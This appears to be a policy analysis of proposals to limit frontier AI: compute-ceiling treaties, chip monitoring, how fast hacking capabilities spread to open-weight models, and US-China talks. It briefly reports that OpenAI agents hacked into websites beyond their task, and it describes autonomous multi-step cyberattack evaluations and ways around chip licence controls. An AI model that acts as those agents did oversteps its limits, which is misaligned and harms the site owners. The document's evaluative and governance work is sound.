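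Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any. A fairer timetable might not have saved the plan, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his scientists tested their first bomb four years later.

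The second attempt, the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, drops the NPT's two classes of state. No member may make, own, test or use a nuclear weapon, threaten to use one, or host another country's. A nuclear-armed state can join if it agrees to destroy its weapons on a fixed schedule. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, an ETH Zürich paper, Finke (2026) counts 95 signatories, none of them nuclear-armed. The nuclear powers and nearly all their allies boycotted the negotiations, so the treaty mostly binds governments that had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. Its supporters hope it will gradually make the weapons disreputable, but no warheads have yet been dismantled because of it.

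To avoid both failures, an AI rule for everyone would need the leading powers to join at the start and to stop at the same time.

### A ceiling on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, worked mainly on technical AI safety until 2023, when it began to concentrate on policy (Barnett and Scher, 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*). The same year, Miotti and Wasil drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). MIRI's technical governance team has since produced a full draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

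For the purposes of the treaty, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI system able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They argue that developers do not know how to give such a system safe goals, because its behaviour results from automated training and nobody can reliably explain it. Solving this problem could take decades. They cite a survey of AI researchers in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task.

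A halt by only some countries would mostly change who built more advanced AI first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

The case for one rule depends on superintelligence being uncontrollable. If developers learned to build one that obeyed its owner, it would matter again who owned it, and governments would face both an arms race among the leaders and the separate risk of others acquiring the technology. Scher and colleagues reply that a halt would hold off those dangers too. It would, but a government that worried mainly about terrorists or a rival's army could choose a less drastic measure.

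The draft sorts training runs by the amount of compute they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
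| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

This is a low ceiling. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Belfield's extra scrutiny would begin only at 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute. They point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which navies scrapped warships they already had. The ceiling is an absolute threshold, like the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium, but it is a cautious guess, whereas the IAEA's figure is based on physics.

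By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the treaty, the models' owners could keep running them, but latecomers could not train comparable ones. The treaty's starting date would therefore work a little like the NPT's cutoff of 1 January 1967. The inequality would be milder, since many of these models have open weights.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors cannot enforce a ceiling on training unless they know where the chips are. The draft lets people keep unregistered hardware with up to the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would reach the limit.

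The number comes from a calculation of training time. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Sixteen of them, busy half the time, would average 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second, reaching 10²² FLOP in about seven days and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could run modest experiments, but a banned run would be very slow.

Each member would have 120 days to move every larger cluster into declared sites and register the chips. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

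Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing, using cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work. They might also require slow cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training a model needed much faster connections than running a finished one, so slow cables would obstruct training but still allow finished models to run.

The United States and China would run the agreement as the first members of its Executive Council. Either could veto a decision, and together they could amend the treaty without a vote of the other parties. Scher and colleagues say this arrangement reflects who leads in AI. Unlike Baruch's proposal, it also would not require a great power to give up its veto.

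The drawback is that a surprise inspection needs the votes of both China and the United States, so either could block one on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this. Each country would run its own intelligence effort, the treaty's technical staff would have to share everything they learned with both, and whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. The other side would also learn a good deal from a refusal, though a refusal would not prove cheating.

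Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty. They outline gradual steps, starting with a joint declaration by the two leaders, followed by confidential exchanges about powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs, and only later the ceiling.

### Progress without more computing power

A ceiling on compute does not stop researchers from finding better methods. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would match a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 needed.

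Members would therefore also prohibit or monitor research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites, and on faster AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Research on AI for particular jobs, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal. The closest precedent is American nuclear law, which since 1946 has treated information about bomb design as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it.

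Checking compliance would mean tracking people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 research staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier work. Officials from the two powers could interview them, follow their employment and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as an international centre paid Soviet weapons scientists after 1994. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the draft's commentary concedes that a few researchers working on a different approach with ordinary computers might go unnoticed.

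Surveillance of researchers and government control of chips would also be useful to an authoritarian ruler. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence would leave between one and ten people in charge of it. That comparison persuades only readers who think superintelligence is close. To anyone else, the treaty would take away some freedom now to prevent a loss of freedom that might never happen.

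Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, aim for a similar halt but would build it into the hardware. Their "Compute Pause Button" would combine limits inside the chips with a register of chip owners, export controls and production quotas. Under one version, each chip would perform a fixed number of operations and then stop or slow down until an authority renewed its licence. The authority would pause AI development by refusing to renew licences.

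Suppose each chip's licence allows 10²⁰ operations before it must be renewed. An H100 running half the time would use that up in a little over a day. A thousand chips could perform 10²³ operations between renewals, well below a ceiling of 10²⁴, but ten thousand chips could reach the ceiling without renewing any licences. The authority would therefore have to know how many chips each developer controlled, which makes a register of chips as important as the lock on each one.

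Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that manufacturers could add such licences to existing chips within about a year through a software update, though a well-funded government might bypass them. Tamper-proof versions need several more years of research. Limits on how many chips can work together are already becoming less effective, because researchers at Google DeepMind have trained large models over connections about a hundred times slower than developers used to need.

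The pause proposal has no mechanism for restricting research. A panel of experts would lower the ceiling whenever a model matched earlier results with less compute. That would work for a while, but if the ceiling had to fall by two-thirds a year, it would drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² operations in a little over four years, and 16 unregistered chips can do 10²² operations in a week. Toner's objection to controls on a fixed capability therefore applies in full. It is also the main reason Scher and colleagues give for restricting research, a step they call "normally a bad idea".

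Their draft also assumes that nobody has yet built a dangerous system. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research. Newer models may have made that judgement out of date. If so, inspectors would need to know how every large data centre was using its models, which is much harder to check than whether someone is training a new one.

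### How quickly a member could leave

Finke asks how an agreement of this sort should end. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a compute ceiling, while some weaker states have stayed out. He also assumes that members cannot switch off one another's chips, so little except reputation keeps a great power from breaking the agreement.

Finke bases the notice period for leaving the agreement on a scenario in which a country outside it, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the ceiling and starts to build a data centre for them. The members want to be free to train again before that country can overtake them. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months to build, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four months, so he recommends four months' notice.

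Suppose the newcomer starts building on 1 January and finishes on 1 May, and a member gives notice on the day construction starts.

| Period of notice | Member may train from | Compared with the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| NPT: three months | 1 April | One month earlier |
| Finke: four months | 1 May | The same day |
| ABM Treaty: six months | 1 July | Two months later |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons: twelve months | 1 January | Eight months later |

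Finke's survey gives the NPT's notice period for withdrawal as six months, but Article X says three. The nuclear notice periods did not come from any such race. A state that leaves the NPT may be years away from a bomb, and the United States had no defence against long-range missiles that it could switch on when it left the ABM Treaty.

The four-month figure depends on what the members know. If they noticed the construction site a month late, they would be free a month after the newcomer was ready. They might still finish first, because they would already have data centres and more experience, while the newcomer would have yet to train its model.

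The time a newcomer needs is even more sensitive to the ceiling. Finke proposes a limit of roughly the compute that a single American data centre contributes to a frontier training run today. MIRI's limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s busy half the time would reach in about 12 days. Those chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices and would not need a gigawatt site. A newcomer could therefore be ready in much less than four months, and the notice would have to shrink to weeks. A low ceiling makes it more important to keep chips away from outsiders.

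The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making machines. Afterwards it would still face sabotage or attack if it tried to build superintelligence. This protects everyone else from the country that leaves, whereas Finke's rule protects a member from being overtaken. The draft's rule would probably work against a small state, but it is hard to see who would enforce it against the United States.

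Finke would also give the agreement a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the ceiling. If the members could not agree on them, they could add two years or let the agreement end. He borrows the idea from the ozone agreements, in which governments agreed in 1985 to study the problem and set binding limits two years later. The AI limits, however, would apply from the first day. The conditions are hard to write. If members promised to raise the ceiling after several years without serious AI accidents, for example, anyone who wanted to keep the limit could arrange an accident.

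### Countries that refuse to sign

If no outsider could reach the frontier, Finke would drop the right to withdraw altogether. Scher and colleagues think the United States and China could bring in nearly every other country through security benefits, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions. A country that still refused could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need permission to buy other advanced chips.

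If that failed, members could sabotage or bomb a project as a last resort. They would have to publish their aims and stop once the danger had passed, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft's commentary cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. Like those strikes, an attack on data centres might leave inspectors unsure how much had survived and where it was.

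Export controls, sanctions and threats against outsiders are the tools of a diffusion track, so a single ceiling still needs two kinds of enforcement, one between two powers that distrust each other and another against countries that stay out. Supporters can fairly answer that, unlike the NPT, the rule would hold the United States and China to the same limit as everyone else. But those two countries would also decide who could buy chip-making machines and would send the inspectors who approve other countries' training runs.

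Scher and colleagues expect separate agreements, rather than a single document, to cover different parts of the plan, much as the IAEA Statute, the NPT and START are separate treaties. Their position allows for different parties and tools, provided that nobody, leader or latecomer, may exceed the ceiling.

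## How fast a dangerous AI capability spreads

Supporters of all three positions accept that an AI capability tends to spread once somebody has built it, but they disagree about how long that takes and whether the delay is useful. Researchers have now measured the delay for at least some capabilities.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure the spread by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it reported that the best open-weight models had been about three months behind the best closed ones on this index since January 2023. It put the lag at four months for the first five months of 2026.

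For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which the closed frontier was not clearly ahead of it. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. If the open-weight model beat an earlier closed model in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations, Epoch counted it as having caught up. This rule is generous to open-weight models, and the lag would have been six months if Epoch had required them to have the higher score.

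Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025. By the stricter rule, the best closed models had been ahead of Kimi K2.6 for at least five months. It might count as level with Gemini 3 Pro by the generous rule, because its plausible scores run from 148.4 to 159.3.

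Epoch says the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Companies also sometimes hold back their best models, which leaves part of the frontier out of the comparison. A separate Epoch comparison found that Chinese models were on average seven months behind American ones. Most leading open-weight models are now Chinese, so the difference between four and seven months probably comes more from the methods and the years covered than from nationality.

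An average over many subjects is a poor guide to how fast any particular dangerous capability spreads. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking alone in July 2026 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems a data analyst might solve to problems for someone with ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. On simulated networks, which require a long chain of steps, it only matched a closed model from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

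AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence, because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar view of GLM-5.2, judging that it was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

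Estimates for a single model can differ by several months. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the frontier, while AISI put it five months behind on its short hacking tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's hacking index. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, estimated that the same model was about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

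| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability, since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Epoch's country comparison | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, general ability | 8 months |
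| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| NIST, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 and leading American models, hacking only | About 4 months |

The lag has shrunk in AISI's estimates and grown in Epoch's general ones, but both changes are about as large as the disagreements over a single model, so neither can safely be called a trend. Every estimate in the table is under a year. Defenders could have somewhat longer, since a developer may know what its model can do months before releasing it.

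### How quickly the cost of catching up falls

Estimates vary widely on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that the compute language models needed to reach a given score on text prediction halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, falling by a factor of about 3 a year. In December 2025 Epoch estimated a factor of about 6 a year, with wide uncertainty, and MIRI estimated 16 to 60. The draft treaty from MIRI's team assumes only about 3.

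The estimates probably differ because they measure different things. How well a model predicts text depends mainly on the first stage of training, while much of the usefulness of recent models comes from later stages. Followers can also skip experiments that failed for the leader, and they sometimes train on the leader's output. An estimate based on what followers spend includes all these savings.

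Two comparisons from Epoch AI's list of models give very different rates for how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score falls. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 passed its score 21 months later with 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as much, so the compute needed fell by at least 2.8 times a year. GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Kimi K2.5 came within two points of its score less than six months later with 5.8 × 10²⁴, which would be a fall of more than a hundredfold a year. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and one pair of models is far too little to establish a rate, but the comparison makes MIRI's range look less extreme.

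Suppose a dangerous capability initially requires 10²⁶ FLOP, and governments control every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it drops below the threshold after log 10 / log *r* years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until the capability falls below 10²⁵ FLOP | Time if the line is 10²⁴ | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
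| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 2.8 × 10²² |

A $31 million cluster of a thousand H100 chips, busy half the time, would need about four months to perform 10²⁵ operations. Once reproducing the capability took fewer operations than that, many companies could afford to do it without telling anyone. After the required computation had fallen at the fastest rate for two years, 16 chips could do it in about three weeks.

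Lowering the threshold tenfold doubles the time in this example, but it also subjects many more ordinary developers to controls. Even a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have missed some of the most important followers. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 each took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

These followers caught up faster than the lowest estimate would predict. If the compute required falls by a factor of 3 a year, it falls by less than a third in four months, too little for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute to catch up. One explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another committee, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees are not neutral, since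 they want Washington to penalize the practice, and Chinese developers have made real advances of their own. But if distillation explains even part of the speed, American companies could lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking accounts that collect their models' answers for training.

### The 32-step attack

AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers, to test whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself. The model must complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

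An open-weight model, Kimi K3, has since completed the attack too. Moonshot released it as an online service on 16 July, and the British and American institutes tested it within a week. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot then published the weights, as TechInformed reported. Within several months, possibly fewer than four, the capability therefore went from a single restricted model to one that anyone with enough hardware can run.

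Kimi K3 was much less reliable than the leading models. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, and the strongest of those finished in six or seven out of ten attempts. The institutes also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. It never turned one into full control of the target, whereas the leading models did so for 20 on average. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap, which would make sense if American companies' safeguards block most requests for attacks and leave followers little to copy.

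Unreliable attacks can still be dangerous if the attacker can repeat them. With a one-in-ten chance each time, 22 attempts would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that a full-length run on GLM-5.2 cost $46, so 22 runs would cost about $1,000. However, the one-in-ten rate comes from a single success in ten runs, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The simulated network also has no defenders, was built with a route for the attacker, and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms. On a monitored network, each failed attempt could alert the defenders.

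GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, came closer to the frontier. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar test, The Straits Times reported. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos. Anthropic competes with Z.ai but had no obvious reason to make its own restricted model look easy to match.

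Attackers can also use open-weight models to exploit security fixes. When programmers publish a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw before users install the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 did this with Firefox fixes, producing working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. A delay of several months between the frontier and an open-weight model does not help with flaws that defenders reveal after the open-weight model is released.

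On 1 December AISI announced that two newer closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no planted route, in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off some Windows protections, and no security team was watching. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by the lag AISI measured in July, one should solve Zero Energy by about mid-2027. AISI cautioned in July that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the closed models' recent jumps.

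### What slows the spread

Somebody who obtains a model still has to pay to run it. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run against Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so $1 million would buy nearly 6,000 of them. That cost does little to stop a criminal group from attempting a few attacks. It matters much more to a government that wants AI to do the work of a million researchers, because that would take large data centres. Limits on compute can restrain people who need a dangerous capability at great scale, but the disasters that worry most supporters of a diffusion track might take only one successful use.

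These prices come from companies that run models for customers. An attacker who wants privacy needs hardware with enough memory to hold the whole model, and the biggest open-weight models do not fit on a home computer. This obstacle is also temporary. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

The rising cost of building frontier models is a stronger barrier, but it protects only the leader's advantage. Toner's distinction between frontier and fixed-capability targets applies here, because a follower who cannot afford next year's best model may still afford one as good as last year's. A lead can be enough in computer security, where the two sides compete directly. A defender with GPT-6.2 Astra could look for weaknesses that an attacker with Kimi K3 would miss. Since GPT-5.6 Sol failed against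 Zero Energy every time, an organisation that protected its network to the same standard could probably resist the models that attackers can download today. A lead gives much less protection against someone whose model is already good enough to help them make a pathogen.

Developers can also withhold a model's weights, and Chinese companies have begun to follow American ones in doing this. Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without weights, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Tencent removed some hacking abilities from Hy4 before releasing it, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Models that officials consider "world-leading" could also face limits on use abroad.

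These changes are too recent to appear in most of the measured lags, and they could make next year's lags longer. That would be good news for supporters of a diffusion track, who need Beijing to see the danger for itself. Removing hacking material from a model's training is also harder to reverse than teaching the model to refuse, because the knowledge is missing rather than blocked. But someone with the weights could still train the model in the missing skills, and general programming ability is useful to attackers anyway. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety firm Fangcun AI, called removing the material a good balance between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

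### Releases that nobody can undo

A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that the company permanently loses all four options once it publishes the weights. Users can then remove the safeguards, share copies and run the model where nobody can monitor them. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, so the testers asked again. GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of the attacks Irregular requested.

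Z.ai waited two weeks before releasing GLM-5.3's weights so that it could test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Two weeks is enough to repair some software, and a developer that waits can still publish later, but it cannot recall weights once it has released them.

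The risk of a mistake also grows with the number of developers. Suppose ten developers each finish a dangerous model in a year, and each has a 95 per cent chance of recognising the danger and withholding the weights. The chance that at least one publishes is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and one release is enough to make the capability available to everyone. A single careless nuclear exporter did less damage, because each buyer still had to obtain its own equipment and material.

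Withholding every model also has drawbacks. AISI notes that open-weight models let people keep their data private, rely on a system that no supplier will change, and do safety research that requires access to the weights. A hospital that cannot send patient records to a foreign company may have good reason to want an open-weight model. The fact that a release is permanent is therefore a stronger reason to test models before publication than to ban publication in general.

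### How a frontier limit affects what can spread

Limits on American and Soviet arsenals never changed what another country needed to build its first bomb. The first nuclear weapons were already 27 years old when Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I.

A binding cap on frontier AI would also limit what can later spread, but only if governments set it low enough and early enough. Suppose model scores rise by 10 points a year, open-weight models are six months behind the frontier, and a model becomes dangerous at 100. If the frontier is now at 95, the best open-weight model is at 90.

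| Limit on the frontier | Frontier reaches 100 | Open-weight models reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | After 6 months | After 12 months |
| 95, starting now | Never | Never |
| 105, starting now | After 6 months | After 12 months |

A limit of 95, below the dangerous level, prevents the dangerous capability from spreading even with no controls on who may have a model. Open-weight models catch up with the leaders after six months and then stop improving. A limit of 105, above the dangerous level, does not delay the spread at all, although it might still prevent worse dangers later. The benefit depends on governments setting the limit below the dangerous level before anyone reaches that level.

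This example assumes that governments can cap capability directly. The draft treaties mostly cap compute, and a fixed compute cap limits capability less as training methods improve. If methods become 16 times as efficient each year, after two years a training run at the cap would be equivalent to one using 256 times as much compute with the original methods. At the rate MIRI's draft assumes, it would be equivalent to 9 times as much. By itself, such a cap might delay the dangerous capability and its spread only briefly.

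The limit would also end the defenders' head start. While the frontier keeps moving, a company with access to the best closed model is several months ahead of an attacker with a downloaded one. Under the limit of 95, both would have equally capable models after six months. But the threat would also stop growing, so defenders could fix the vulnerabilities that existing models can find without a stronger model finding more. This is a good trade where defenders are slow but can finish the repairs, as with old software in hospitals and water systems, and less so where they need a better model than the attackers have to keep up.

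Distillation makes a limit on the leading developers more effective. If the House committees are right about how much China takes from American models, Chinese progress might slow once it had caught up with a paused United States, because there would be no better model to copy. A pause would then put the United States at less of a disadvantage than talk of a race implies. The evidence is too weak for a government to rely on this, since nobody has seen what the leading Chinese developers would do without a stronger model to learn from.

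Whether a limit could still prevent the spread depends on the capability. It is too late for hacking at the level of The Last Ones, because Kimi K3's weights are already public. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' biological abilities would "soon" be enough to do harm, which implies he thought they were not yet. If he is right, a limit on the frontier could still keep that capability from spreading, but governments would have to choose the limit before anyone had shown where the danger begins.

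## Whether leading states would limit themselves and others accept exclusion

A limit on a dangerous AI capability would require the United States and China to forgo something that has not yet done them much harm, and most other countries to accept that they will not get it either. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to such a limit. Whether they will depends partly on how threatened each feels and partly on whether each could detect cheating by the other.

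### How exposed the two leaders feel

Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue in 2025 work for RAND that the NPT became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other. A government that expects to win an arms race has little reason to limit itself or to work with its rival to police other countries. Nuti's history of the 1960s fits this account, since he thought Washington turned against sharing nuclear weapons once Soviet missiles could destroy American cities.

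The United States and China are exposed to each other's use of AI. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of a spying campaign against about 30 targets, and had broken into roughly four of them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview the following April, a Chinese security analyst complained that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had brought out a machine gun. Both countries also face danger from accidents. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If agents did that to a Chinese power company, Beijing might suspect that someone had ordered it.

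By the late 1960s neither superpower could escape the other's missiles by building more of its own, but a government may believe it can escape the danger from a rival's AI by building more advanced AI itself. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one. A leader who accepts that will respond to the danger by speeding up. But speeding up also makes a country more likely to lose control of its own AI. Mutual vulnerability on AI therefore depends on whether leaders take loss of control seriously, and in Shenzhen Donald Trump described the technology as "almost completely good".

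American officials also do not talk about China as an equal. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said in December that Washington wanted strategic stability with China and was not trying to strangle it, but that it insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026).

Anthropic reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Boudreaux and colleagues. Its paper *2028* (2026) argues that talks with China on AI safety will go best if the United States is far ahead, and that tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027.

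A large lead would make it easier for the leading state to be cautious. If American developers spent six months testing a system before continuing, an 18-month lead would leave them a year ahead, while a five-month lead would leave them a month behind. But a large lead would give the other side no reason to accept a limit. Moscow turned down American proposals in 1946 and 1964, when it was far behind, and signed SALT I only after it had caught up.

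The nuclear record consists of only a handful of cases, all involving the same rival. Some recent evidence also supports Anthropic's position. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence that America is ahead makes it easier for him to approve talks. But talks fall well short of limits, and Chan also considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

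### The talks so far

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. In September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first meeting, which took place within the regular trade consultations.

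Trump and Xi Jinping announced a permanent dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", because Trump prefers that term for AI of any kind, while China's State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both texts. In them, the two governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither text contains any limits.

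United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had set the next round for 27 November. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested possible topics in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides might try to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They might also decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a government that fails to report one. Neither government seems to have announced a result by early December, so it is unclear whether the meeting happened.

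Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Without these details the incident channel has little content. Officials and journalists often compare it to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline did not limit any weapons, and SALT I, which did, came nine years later. The hotline was useful because it could stop a misunderstanding from becoming a war, and an AI channel might do the same.

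After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the new agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. As Bessent described it, it would allow a commander to approve a machine's targets in two seconds. Nobody has said which decisions count, or how either side would know that the other had kept its word.

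### What the American companies have promised

In September, Dario Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Neither promise covers the pace of development. Companies that slowed down together without government approval might face an antitrust case, and a company that slowed down alone would lose customers.

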